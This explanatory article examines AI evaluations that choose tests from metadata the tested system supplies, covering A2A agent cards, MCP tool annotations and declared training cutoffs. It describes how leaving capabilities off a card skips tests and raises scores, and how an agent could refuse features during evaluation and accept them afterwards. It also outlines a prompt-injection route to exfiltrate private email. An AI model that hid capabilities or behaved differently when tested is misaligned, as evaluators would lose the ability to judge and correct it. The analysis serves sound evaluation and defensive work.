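# AI evaluations that rely on metadata supplied by the system being tested

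## What does it mean for a tested system to select its own tests?

An AI evaluation runs an AI system on a set of tasks, scores the results and uses the score to make a judgement, for example that a model writes working code or that a company can safely release it. Someone must first choose the tasks and decide what score is good enough. These choices often depend on facts about the system, such as its version, the date of its training data, the tools it can use and the job it will do. When the evaluator gets these facts from the system itself or from the company that built it, as frequently happens, the system or company helps select the tests.

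### The parts of an evaluation

The system under test is the model, agent or product that the evaluator wants to judge, together with any software around the model. The software between the model and the evaluator is the wrapper. It may be an API service that accepts requests over the internet, a router that passes each request to one of several models, or an agent harness, the layer that lets a model act on files and websites. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four defining parts of an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation, a set of tools, management of what text reaches the model, and some control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A wrapper therefore changes what a system can do, and it often also reports facts about the system.

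Despite the similar name, the evaluation harness belongs to the evaluator. It is the software that selects tests, runs them and records the scores. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 harnesses and found a common five-stage workflow: setting up the software, specifying the model and data, running the model, scoring its output and reporting the result. The paper distinguishes the harness from the benchmark, which supplies the tasks, reference answers and scoring metric. The test suite is the set of tests that one system gets, and the pass mark is the lowest score that counts as success. Selection metadata is any reported fact that determines a system's tests, their settings or their pass mark.

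In many evaluations, metadata from the tested system has little effect on which tests are run. About 40% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied run every model through fixed, published collections of tasks, so a false version number would mislabel the result without changing the questions. Official guidance also leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which represents ten members including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises evaluators to settle their objective first and then pick tests that serve it. But it also recommends that tests resemble the conditions of real use, and that evaluators take special care over too-easy tests when the model is a "frontier" one. Evaluators therefore need to know how customers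 use the model and whether it counts as frontier. If the developer supplies that information, the metadata still influences the choice of tests, because it shapes the objective.

### How a report changes a verdict

Write *m* for the reported metadata. The evaluator has a rule that turns each *m* into a test suite S(*m*) and a pass mark, or threshold, T(*m*). The system passes if

score on S(*m*) ≥ T(*m*).

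If the true metadata is *m\**, reporting *m* corrupts the verdict when the system passes under *m* but would fail under *m\**, or the other way round. This can happen even when every question is sound, every answer is graded correctly, and the rule is sensible.

Suppose an evaluator uses 100 questions to test two classes of system. A "small assistant" must answer at least 70 correctly to pass, and an "autonomous agent", which acts without a person approving each step, must answer at least 90 correctly. A system that answers 82 correctly passes if its developer calls it a small assistant and fails if its developer calls it an autonomous agent. The class affects the result only for systems that answer 70 to 89 questions correctly.

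The choice of test suite can change the verdict even when the pass mark is the same. Suppose both classes need 70%, but the suite for autonomous agents adds 50 tasks that involve using tools, and this system completes 20 of them. Its score as an agent is 102 out of 150, or 68%, and it fails. If it is classed as a small assistant, it isn't given those tasks and passes with 82%. A wrong suite is harder to correct afterwards than a wrong pass mark. The evaluator can compare a recorded score with the right pass mark, but has no results for the missing tests until someone runs them.

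*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes leaked answers and tampered graders as shortcuts that let an agent score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. False selection metadata is a different problem, because the score can be a valid measurement even though the evaluator ran the wrong tests or applied the wrong pass mark.

### Where the metadata comes from

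An evaluator can get *m* from four places: the model's own answer, the wrapper's fields, files shipped with the model, and the developer's statement.

**The model's own answer** can reflect information from its training or the current prompt, such as its developer's name or a list of tools that the wrapper has just described. It cannot reliably supply facts that appear in neither, such as which version the service loaded this morning. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) put identity questions to four reasoning models. They gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. A family name is little help in choosing tests if versions within the family need different ones.

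Models answer questions about their own ability and conduct less accurately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it would complete, although most predictions beat chance. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including whether they would cave to pushback or lie under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation (+0.04) with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, so the accuracy the predictions did have appears to come from general knowledge about AI assistants.

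**The wrapper's fields** include the model name in an API response and the agent card, a JSON file in which an agent describes its identity, capabilities and endpoints under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A wrapper can hold operating facts that the model lacks, such as which tools are on and which address it sends requests to. It has no information about what the model learned in training, and if it buys the model from another service, it can only repeat the name that service gives. The caller has even less information because, as *Forty Questions* (2026) points out, a caller sees neither the model's weights nor how the provider serves them. That study identified models from their one-word answers and matched 92 of 96 endpoints to the model they named. So the model name is usually right, but a caller can't tell from the name alone when it is wrong.

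Files shipped with the model, such as a configuration file or a model card, can record facts settled at release: the architecture, the maximum input length, the licence and the date of the training data. They don't reflect later events unless someone edits them. A person who retrains the model on new data, compresses it or connects it to tools may copy the old file without updating it.

**The developer's statement** draws on the widest knowledge, but the developer also has the most to gain from a pass. The developer has the training data, the computing records, the internal test results and a plan for how people will use the product. It may not know what customers do with the product, or what abilities the model has that nobody looked for. Even a correct statement can lack the information an evaluator needs. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models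 on dated economic facts. Llama-3.3-70B's developer gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, the date after which the model should have no training data, but the model's accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021. The cutoff may describe the training data correctly and still be a poor guide to what the model retained.

### When reliance becomes risky

Taking a reported fact on trust endangers the verdict when three conditions hold together:

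1. The field changes the tests, their settings or the pass mark.
2. The tested side controls the field.
3. Nothing checks the field against independent evidence before the verdict.

If the evaluator only prints a version number on the cover of its report, a false number does not affect the result. The developer does not control a class that the evaluator assigns from its own measurements. A declared maximum input length does little harm if the harness first sends one input of that length and one longer, and checks the responses.

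*Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, describes a general form of this weakness, in which a protection depends on an input that an untrusted party can modify. In one of its examples, a medical records program checks a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the user's browser, to see whether the user has already logged in. An attacker who sets the cookie to 1 bypasses the password check. Selection metadata can fail in the same way, because a false value can prevent the test that would have detected it from running.

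MITRE advises designers to avoid relying on submitted inputs where they can, and otherwise to add encryption and integrity checks that reveal tampering. Only the first half of that advice applies well to these evaluations, because an integrity check can show that nobody altered a statement after the tested system sent it, but not that the statement was true.

Ordinary input validation won't prevent false declarations either. A harness with flawless validation would still accept "small assistant" from an autonomous agent, because "small assistant" is a permitted value. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 problems that users and developers had reported in evaluation harnesses, and attributed 17.2% of them to missing or weak validation. That figure covers invalid values of every kind, so it doesn't estimate how often false declarations get through.

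### Why under-declaring is harder to catch

Using a supplier's statement to choose the tests is an old practice, and often a reasonable one. *Recommendation X.290* (1995), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, sets out how a laboratory tests whether network equipment follows a communication protocol. The ITU still lists it as in force. The supplier fills in a questionnaire, the implementation conformance statement, listing the capabilities it has implemented. A second form gives technical details for testing. The laboratory reviews the statement against the protocol's rules, then uses both forms to select a subset of the full suite to run, as in S(*m*).

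The arrangement makes sense because protocols contain options. A device that leaves out an option breaks no rule, but a test for that option would fail it. Every suite tests the mandatory capabilities, whatever the supplier writes. The review also catches a statement that omits something mandatory, though it only compares the statement with the rules and does not examine the device.

According to ITU, capability testing covers the mandatory capabilities and the options that the supplier declares as supported, but not the options that the supplier declares as unsupported. If a supplier claims an option that the device lacks, the added test will expose the false claim. But leaving out an option that the device has removes the only tests that would reveal it or any fault in how it works. The test kit for the A2A protocol applies a similar rule to agent cards. An undeclared option may be a nuisance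 in a network device, but an undeclared capability may be what a safety evaluator is looking for.

The added tests catch over-declaring only if they are good enough to fail a system that lacks the ability. The asymmetry between over-declaring and under-declaring also requires a field that can be overstated or understated, such as a list of capabilities, a tier or a date. A system under-declares a date when it gives a knowledge cutoff earlier than the true one, so that questions it may have seen in training count as new to it. A false model name is not an overstatement or understatement in itself, and whether it leads to easier tests depends on the name.

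Models' answers about themselves err in both directions. Barkan and colleagues found that models overstate their abilities, which a test of the task would expose. Models can also understate what they know. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts in their controlled set correctly, but marked only 38% as known in the full sample. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. An evaluator who chose tests based on these answers would tend to catch exaggerated skill but miss unreported knowledge and harmful behaviour.

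### Error, stale data and deception

A metadata value can be wrong from the start without anyone intending it. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid questions about identity inside puzzles, stories and images and put them to 16 models. The share of conversations in which a model directly named a wrong identity as its own ranged from 0% to 82%. Krishna and Jain suspect the cause is distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which may pass on the other model's name along with its skills. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment measured answers, not training histories. The questions were also designed to trip the models up, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when asked outright.

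Stale data was accurate until the system changed. Blandfort and Pawar produced an example by training models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but also shifted the behaviour, so a retrained model partly described its earlier version. A model card also becomes stale if nobody updates it after a new release.

Deception requires someone to report a value they know is false in order to get a better result. The formula has no term for motive, so the system with 82% gets a pass as a small assistant whether its class came from a slip, last year's form or a lie. A wrong field is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. An investigator would need more, such as internal records with the correct value or a run of errors that all favour the same party. The remedy depends on the cause. Requiring developers to renew their declarations at every update deals with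 stale data but doesn't stop a determined liar. Penalties for false statements don't help when a model gives the wrong name because of its training.

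## What happens when undeclared capabilities are not tested?

The test kit for the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a public, working example of an evaluation that chooses tests using metadata supplied by the tested system. A2A is an open standard that lets AI agents from different developers find each other and exchange tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and the specification reached its stable version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Each agent publishes an agent card, which the kit uses to decide which optional features to test. An agent that leaves a feature off its card avoids the tests for that feature and can score higher as a result.

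### How the kit turns a card into a grade

The manual for the version that tests A2A 0.3 is a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, named after the group that maintains the protocol. A full run has roughly these steps:

1. The kit fetches the agent card from the agent's server.
2. It runs the mandatory tests, which cover core operations such as sending a message or cancelling a task, and the card's required fields. A single failure makes the agent non-compliant.
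3. It looks up the optional capabilities on the card. Two important ones are streaming, in which the agent sends updates over an open connection while it works, and push notifications, in which it sends them to a web address that the client supplies. If the card declares a capability, its tests become mandatory. Otherwise the kit skips them.
4. It looks up the transports on the card, the technical formats in which the agent exchanges messages. If there are several, the kit checks that the agent behaves the same way over each of them. If there is only one, it skips the comparison.
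5. It runs quality tests, for example of how the agent copes with many requests at once, and tests of minor extra features.
6. It computes a score for each category and assigns one of four compliance levels.

The lowest passing level, "Mandatory", requires a perfect score on the mandatory tests. "Recommended" also requires at least 85% on the capability tests and 75% on quality. "Full-featured" raises those two minimums to 95% and 90%, and adds a minimum of 80% on extra features. The manual's sample deployment script blocks agents at the Mandatory level from production but allows those at the Recommended level.

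a2aproject presents the capability tests as a check on honesty, because they catch "false advertising": a capability that an agent declares but doesn't have. An undeclared capability escapes these tests, as it does under the ITU's older scheme.

### How an omission can raise the score

Suppose the kit has 20 capability tests for an agent, and 8 of them concern streaming. The agent passes all 12 other tests but fails 6 of the 8 streaming tests. These counts are illustrative, but the 85% requirement comes from the kit.

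| | Streaming declared | Streaming undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests run | 20 | 12 |
| Tests passed | 14 | 12 |
| Capability score | 70% | 100% |
| Meets the 85% requirement | No | Yes |

The agent's software is the same in both columns. The only difference is one value on the card, which changes from "true" to "false".

The calculation is correct only if the kit excludes skipped tests from the total. If the kit counted them as failures, an agent that left streaming undeclared would score 12 out of 20, or 60%, and would gain nothing by the omission. But an agent that does not support streaming would also get 60%, so this optional feature would in effect be required for the Recommended level.

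More generally, suppose an agent passes *P* of *N* tests overall, and *p* of the *k* tests for one capability. Dropping that capability raises the score exactly when

*p*/*k* < *P*/*N*,

that is, when the agent does worse on that capability than on the whole set. In the example, 25% is below 70%. A developer who cares only about the percentage does best to declare only the agent's strongest capabilities.

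Leaving streaming undeclared changes the verdict only for an agent that would pass four or fewer of the eight streaming tests. With streaming declared, the agent needs 17 passes out of 20 to reach 85%, so it must pass at least five of those eight.

Developers who run the kit automatically on each new version of their code face a stricter rule. By default, any failed capability test fails the automated check, whatever the percentage. One broken streaming test is then reason enough to switch the declaration off, though the developer may have no wish to deceive anyone. In one kind of test, a message's identifier begins with a certain string, and the agent must keep the task running for at least twice the kit's timeout. An agent might stream well for customers and still fail because its developer overlooked this rule.

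Transports create a similar incentive. If an agent works well over one transport and badly over another, its card can list only the first, and the kit will skip the comparison between them. The kit also defaults to the transport that the card marks as preferred, although the person running it can choose another.

Because the card determines how many tests apply, two claims of compliance can cover very different amounts of testing. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*, which announces a Java toolkit, reports conformance over all three standard transports and for both versions of the protocol. actioncard's *Changelog* (2026) reports compliance "across all categories" for an Elixir library. The README of a separately maintained copy of that library, *a2a elixir*, lists push notifications, reconnection to a stream and two of the three transports as not yet implemented. The changelog and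 the README may describe different versions, but under the skip rule both can be true of the same version. A customer who reads only the compliance claim would not learn of the gaps listed in the README.

### When is an omission harmless?

The skip rule makes sense for a conformance kit, which is meant to check whether agents follow the protocol well enough to work together, not to discover everything they can do. a2aproject's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 1.0, advises clients to check an agent's card before using an optional feature. A client that does this never calls an undeclared feature, so a fault in that feature can't affect it. Leaving a half-finished feature off the card may be the responsible choice.

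This defence fails when the feature is present and reachable but undeclared. Callers are advised to read the card first, but they don't have to, and an attacker will ignore the advice. Push notifications, for example, make the agent send task updates to an address that the caller chooses. An agent that handles these addresses carelessly could send private data to the wrong place, and removing the capability from the card would not fix the fault.

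Version 1.0 of the protocol requires an agent to return an error when a client calls a capability that its card doesn't declare. A working undeclared capability therefore breaks the specification, so testers can call undeclared capabilities and check for the error instead of skipping them. The specification covers three capabilities in this way, and checking all of them takes only seven calls: two for streaming, four for push notifications, and one for the extended agent card, a fuller card for clients that log in. Repeating the calls over all three transports brings the total to 21. In the worked example, the agent that left its faulty streaming undeclared would fail as soon as it accepted a streaming request.

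### What the kit for version 1.0 does differently

The newer kit keeps the skip rule but changes how it reports results. SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a guide for people who run the kit, sorts requirements by the specification's wording. Failing a "MUST" requirement blocks compatibility, but failing a "SHOULD" requirement does not. The kit skips "MAY" requirements if the agent doesn't declare the capability. The guide describes a status for each requirement on each transport and mentions no percentage tiers, so the jump from 70% to 100% is specific to the 0.3 kit. A list of results by requirement is harder to misread than a percentage, because a reader can look up streaming and see whether the agent passed.

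The newer kit also appears to call at least one undeclared capability. a2aproject's *Learn About a Requirement* explains that for most requirements, the kit sends a sample request and checks for a successful response, a correctly formatted one or an expected error. SkillsMP's *fix-tck-issue*, a repair guide for the Java toolkit, gives an example of a problem reported from the kit, in which an agent returned the wrong error to a request for the extended card when that capability was off. A tester could find this problem only by making the request. Neither guide describes the same check for streaming or push notifications.

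In January 2026, the developer maeste (2026) submitted the groundwork for the 1.0 kit in *Refactoring*, along with a list of ideas still to be done. One was to have the kit query the agent for its "exposed capabilities" and build the test plan from the answer. This could find capabilities that the card omits if the query tries the operations themselves, but not if it only reads the card.

Checking for refusals would still leave several gaps:

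- **Skills.** The protocol has a standard request for streaming, but none for an undeclared skill. As Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide, a skill on the card consists of names, tags and examples, with no agreed meaning. If a card lists only route planning and the agent can also run commands on a computer, the kit has no standard request that would reveal it.
- **Cards that differ by reader.** The specification lets an agent show logged-in clients extra skills and capabilities on the extended card. An evaluator who reads only the public card may choose too few tests, although nobody has made a false statement. Logging in as an ordinary customer would show the evaluator the same card that customers get.
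- **Unlisted addresses.** The specification says that a card *must* describe each listed connection accurately, but only that it *should* list them all. Leaving one out breaks a weaker rule than describing one wrongly.
- **Changes after the test.** A developer who expects the check can make the agent refuse streaming requests during the evaluation and accept them afterwards.

### How accurate are published cards?

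Many published cards have the wrong structure. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, requested a card from every web host listed in APIs.io, a catalogue of programming interfaces, trying both the current and the older standard address. Of 22,341 hosts, 20,185 answered and 65 served a card. Ten of those cards passed every structural check, 14 had minor faults and 41 failed at least one hard requirement. Fifteen of the 65 were at the older address, where a client that follows the current version wouldn't look.

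The figure of 41 may include some valid cards. Lane graded them against version 1.0 but counted a field called `supportedInterfaces` as an error and expected `additionalInterfaces`, although `supportedInterfaces` is the correct name in that version. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Alpha1* explains that `supportedInterfaces` replaced both `additionalInterfaces` and the card's separate `url` field, so the eight cards Lane faulted for having no `url` might be correct too. Lane also found no protocol version on 40 cards, but the sample card in the 1.0 specification gives the version inside each interface, where a check for the older layout could miss it. Other errors don't depend on the version. Twelve cards, or 18%, gave their skills in the wrong form, and some gave their capabilities as a list where the protocol requires named fields.

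A structural error can change which tests run. Software that looks for a field named "streaming" won't find it in a plain list, and might treat the capability as undeclared. The 0.3 kit partly protects against this because its mandatory tests check the card's required fields.

Lane checked whether the cards had the right form, but not whether their claims were true. Some of the ten cards that passed lead to servers that use a protocol other than A2A. The card from the software company Pydantic names the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as its preferred transport, and the card from Phish.in, a live music archive, also points to an MCP server. Lane thinks companies use the cards as a general way to describe their services to agents, whether or not they use A2A. A card can therefore pass every structural check and still mislead a client or test kit that expects an A2A agent.

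Lane calls a published card a signal that is impossible to fake, because only the provider can put it on the provider's own host. This is a good argument that the provider published the card, but the provider can still write anything in it. The sample is also small and comes from one catalogue of companies that offer APIs, so the error rate among other agents could be quite different.

Cards can also become out of date. The A2A specification recommends that clients save a copy of the card and check with the server later whether it has changed. The server may answer by comparing version numbers, so if a developer turns on a new capability without changing the version number, the client could keep using the old card. An evaluator can avoid this by downloading a fresh copy before each test. Ghumare advises people building agents to test early because "the first bug is almost always in the card,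 not the code", though this is a practitioner's judgement and not a measured rate.

### What does a signed card prove?

A digital signature can reveal tampering but not a false claim. The A2A specification makes signing optional and defines the steps. The provider removes the signature field and certain default values from the card, then puts the rest into a standard order so that the same content always produces the same text. The provider signs that text with a private key. A client prepares the card it received in the same way, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature.

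The signature calculation uses only the card's text, the signature's header and the key, and involves no request to the agent. One of the specification's examples contains `"streaming":false`, and a provider could sign that text even if the agent did stream. If the provider leaves a skill off the card, the signature covers the shorter list and is still valid.

A signature helps against an outsider who alters a card. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their work. If the original was signed, the change makes the signature invalid, and a client that checks the signature will notice. Many clients may not check, because the specification only recommends checking.

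A valid signature also doesn't establish by itself which organisation wrote the card, because it proves only that someone with a particular private key signed it. The signature's header can give a web address for the public key, so a stranger can write a card, sign it and direct clients to the stranger's own key. The client needs other evidence that the key belongs to the named provider, such as a list of trusted keys. Ghumare likewise says that signing protects the card's integrity, but that the client must decide independently whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

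For an evaluator with a trusted key, the main benefit of a signed card is accountability. A saved copy is good evidence of what the provider declared before the test. The evaluator still has to discover any undeclared capability, but the provider then can't easily argue that someone else altered the card.

### How does MCP treat claims about tools?

MCP connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and its rules treat a missing declaration in almost the opposite way. A server that offers tools can attach annotations to describe their behaviour. In a blog post about the annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol list four yes-or-no hints, with the values that a client should assume if the server gives none:

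| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

If an MCP tool has no annotations, a client should assume that it can change or destroy data, is unsafe to call twice and reaches the outside world. A cautious client would then ask the user to confirm before calling it. A missing declaration therefore leads to more caution in MCP, whereas in the A2A kit it leads to fewer tests. MCP developers who want fewer prompts have to add annotations, and forgetting to do so is inconvenient but not dangerous.

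These pessimistic defaults deal with omissions but not with false statements. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. MCP therefore also requires clients to treat every annotation as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust. When developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The final rule was a compromise that leaves each client to decide how much weight to give untrusted annotations.

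The post's distinction between a hint and a contract helps explain when this is safe. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. For example, an error in a tool's display name results in a bad label at worst. A contract has to be true for the system to work safely, so something other than the server's word must enforce it. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the tool can reach.

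The same A2A field can be a hint or a contract, depending on who uses it. For a client choosing how to receive updates, `"streaming":false` is a hint, and if it is wrong, the client misses a convenient option. A test kit that uses the value to skip eight tests relies on it as a contract, because those tests would have revealed an error in the value. A2A requires agents to refuse undeclared operations, which lets an evaluator check the field, but it has no such rule for skills.

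MCP's cautious rules have uneven effects. Many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Most clients also take installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it, so a false annotation may get past the rules once the server is installed. Some developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes instead.

Even accurate annotations may not be enough to choose the right tests, because some risks come from combinations of tools. A tool that searches a user's email may be fairly safe by itself. If the same agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker could put instructions on a page that lead the agent to find private emails and send them out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". An evaluator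 who selected tests for each tool separately could miss this risk, so the selection has to account for everything the agent can use in one session. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Anthropic is working on the next set of annotations. One question on its agenda is whether to evaluate some of them while a tool runs, instead of relying on what the server declares in advance.

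## Can a declared training cutoff keep leaked questions out of a test?

Developers train language models largely on text from the public internet, which includes many test questions and their answers. A model that saw a question in training may answer it from memory, so its score overstates its ability. The usual precaution against this contamination is to use only questions newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Most developers don't publish their training data, so evaluators rely on the cutoff date in the provider's documentation to decide which questions are new.

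### How a date becomes a set of questions

A dated benchmark records when each question became public. If the declared cutoff is *c*, the suite S(*c*) contains every question published after *c*. Declaring a cutoff earlier than the true one therefore adds questions that the model may have memorised, whereas leaving a capability off an agent card removes tests.

LiveCodeBench applies this rule to programming problems. According to *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), the first release contains 400 problems published between May 2023 and March 2024. Evaluators compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its cutoff, and often interpret a lower score on the newer problems as a sign that the model had memorised older ones.

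Evaluators who test forecasting can avoid waiting months for outcomes by asking about past events that happened after the model's cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that providers publish cutoffs to show customers when a model's answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. The cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, and not the user preference data that developers collect afterwards.

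A test of several models needs questions newer than all of their cutoffs. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could rediscover a research paper's central idea by asking yes-or-no questions. The latest reported cutoff among the six was August 2025, so the researchers chose 200 papers that first appeared after that month. They left out newer models, which might have seen the papers.

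Some providers state no training cutoff. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents look for recent changes, assigned their models a cutoff of January 2026, the latest that any provider in the study had reported, and used only later events. This is a reasonable guess, but these models could have newer training data than the others. Readers often can't check such choices. In an audit that *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites, only 54.1% of 159 medical papers on language models stated a training cutoff.

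### What a wrong date does to the score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems spread evenly over the ten months after a model's declared cutoff. The model solves 80% of the problems it has seen in training and 50% of those it hasn't. If the declared date is right, all 100 problems are new and the expected score is 50%. If the training data ran four months longer than declared, the model has seen 40 of the problems. It solves 32 of those and 30 of the other 60, for a score of 62%. With a pass mark of 60%, the model would pass a test it would have failed if all the problems were new.

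More generally, if the model's accuracy is *s* on seen problems and *u* on unseen ones, and it has seen a share *f* of the test, its expected score is

*u* + *f*(*s* − *u*).

The share *f* depends on the length of the error relative to the length of the test window. A given error therefore inflates the score more when the window is short, even though a short window of very recent problems looks like the careful choice. If the window were five months instead of ten, the same four-month error would raise the score to 74%. These figures assume that the model saw every problem published before its true cutoff. Real training data misses many of them, so the effect is usually smaller.

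Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, found a real case of a test window that started too early. One test gave models monthly US economic data with the dates removed and asked them to date it. The window covered the 17 months after January 2025, the reported cutoff of Jia's reference model, but nine of those months fell within the period that another model remembered. That model dated 11 of 16 months correctly, or 69%, which could be mistaken for skilled inference. On the months after the period it remembered, it dated three of eight correctly, or 38%.

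### A clean set of 29 problems

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six mathematics competitions between 2022 and 2025. Experts graded proofs by three models on a scale from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the latest declared cutoff, 1 January 2025, so only the 29 problems from 2025 were new to all three models. Ma and colleagues kept those 29, a fifth of the total, as their clean set. They also compared each model's average grade before and after its own cutoff:

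| Model | Declared cutoff | Problems before / after | Average before | Average after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 June 2024 | 92 / 53 | 3.02 | 2.59 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 January 2025 | 116 / 29 | 2.73 | 1.72 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1 July 2024 | 98 / 47 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 0.40 |

All three models did worse on newer problems, as they would if they had memorised some of the older ones. But the mix of competitions also changes at the cutoff. The models scored highest on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, and ProofBench has no Putnam problems from 2025. Without the Putnam, Gemini's average on the earlier problems falls to about 2.52, and its drop on the newer ones shrinks from 1.01 to about 0.80.

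Results for single competitions are mixed. On problems published after its cutoff, o3 scored 1.25 points lower in the International Mathematical Olympiad but 1.46 points higher in the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. Each competition contributes only five or six problems a year, apart from the Putnam's 12, so one unusually easy or hard year can produce differences this large.

The table also shows that a one-month difference in declared cutoffs can change the number of clean problems, which is 53 for o3 and 47 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. The whole difference comes from the six problems in the 2024 US team selection tests, which Ma and colleagues count as clean for o3 but as possibly contaminated for DeepSeek.

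### Three dates for the same model

An evaluator can look up the training cutoff the provider declares, ask the model for it, or estimate it from the model's answers about dated events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods for 35 models. They grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by topic, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. A good question has an answer that nobody could have predicted before the event, such as the date of an unexpected death.

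Each model answers every question, and another model grades the answers from 0 to 2 by how closely they match the reference. Pęzik and colleagues then order the grades by event date and use an algorithm to split the timeline where the average grade shifts. The algorithm penalizes each extra split so that random variation doesn't produce one. A sharp fall marks a probable cutoff. Grok-4, for example, averaged 1.67 up to November 2024, and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% across the two drops the algorithm found.

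Some of the results, with two dates where accuracy fell in two steps:

| Model | Provider's date | Model's own answer | Estimate from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
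| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 |

Providers declared a cutoff date for 23 of the 35 models. The last fall in accuracy came before the declared date for 17 of those models, in the same month for three, and later for three. Most declared dates are therefore conservative, because the model's knowledge has already declined by then. The clearest exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had partial knowledge of events up to seven months after its declared cutoff, so a test covering events from October 2021 onward would have included material it knew.

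The models' own answers are much worse. They matched the provider's date for six of the 23 models and were too early for the other 17. Like a model's answer about its own name, the date may come from habits learned in training rather than any record of the training data. GPT-OSS-120B's answer would lead an evaluator to treat everything after September 2021 as new, although the model answers questions about the next two years far better than questions about later events.

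A provider's declared cutoff may differ between sources. Pęzik and colleagues found two dates for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 in one source and August 2024 in another. For GPT-OSS-120B, they give July 2024, but Gao and colleagues give June.

Jia's audit covers newer models and estimates the cutoff from a financial task. It gives a model only a month, asks 20 times which way the market moved, and takes the last month in which the rate of recall exceeds 10% as the cutoff. Jia excluded three small models because their answers were no better than guesses. The cutoffs of the other 12 ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the 12 had an official date to compare:

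- Five estimates were three to eight months earlier than the official date. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was June 2025 and the official date December 2025.
- The estimate for Llama 3.1 matched exactly.
- The estimate for GPT-5.4-mini was one month later, which is within the method's margin of error.

Other researchers now use these estimates alongside or in place of providers' dates. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gao and colleagues report both a company document's mention of data collected up to about May 2025 and Jia's estimate of July 2025. A test that relied on the document's date could include two months of material already in the model's training data. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose provider reports no cutoff, they use only Jia's estimate of December 2024.

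### Why agreement between the dates can mislead

All three dates for GPT-4o are October 2023, but they may not be independent. A model trained to refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff will appear to know nothing about those events, even if its training data covers them. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions about events after October 2023.

Paleka and colleagues found a sign that such refusals could hide knowledge of events after the declared cutoff. They asked the same version of GPT-4o when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, to say that its cutoff was November 2023. This time the model gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was announced on 8 November, after the model's declared training cutoff.

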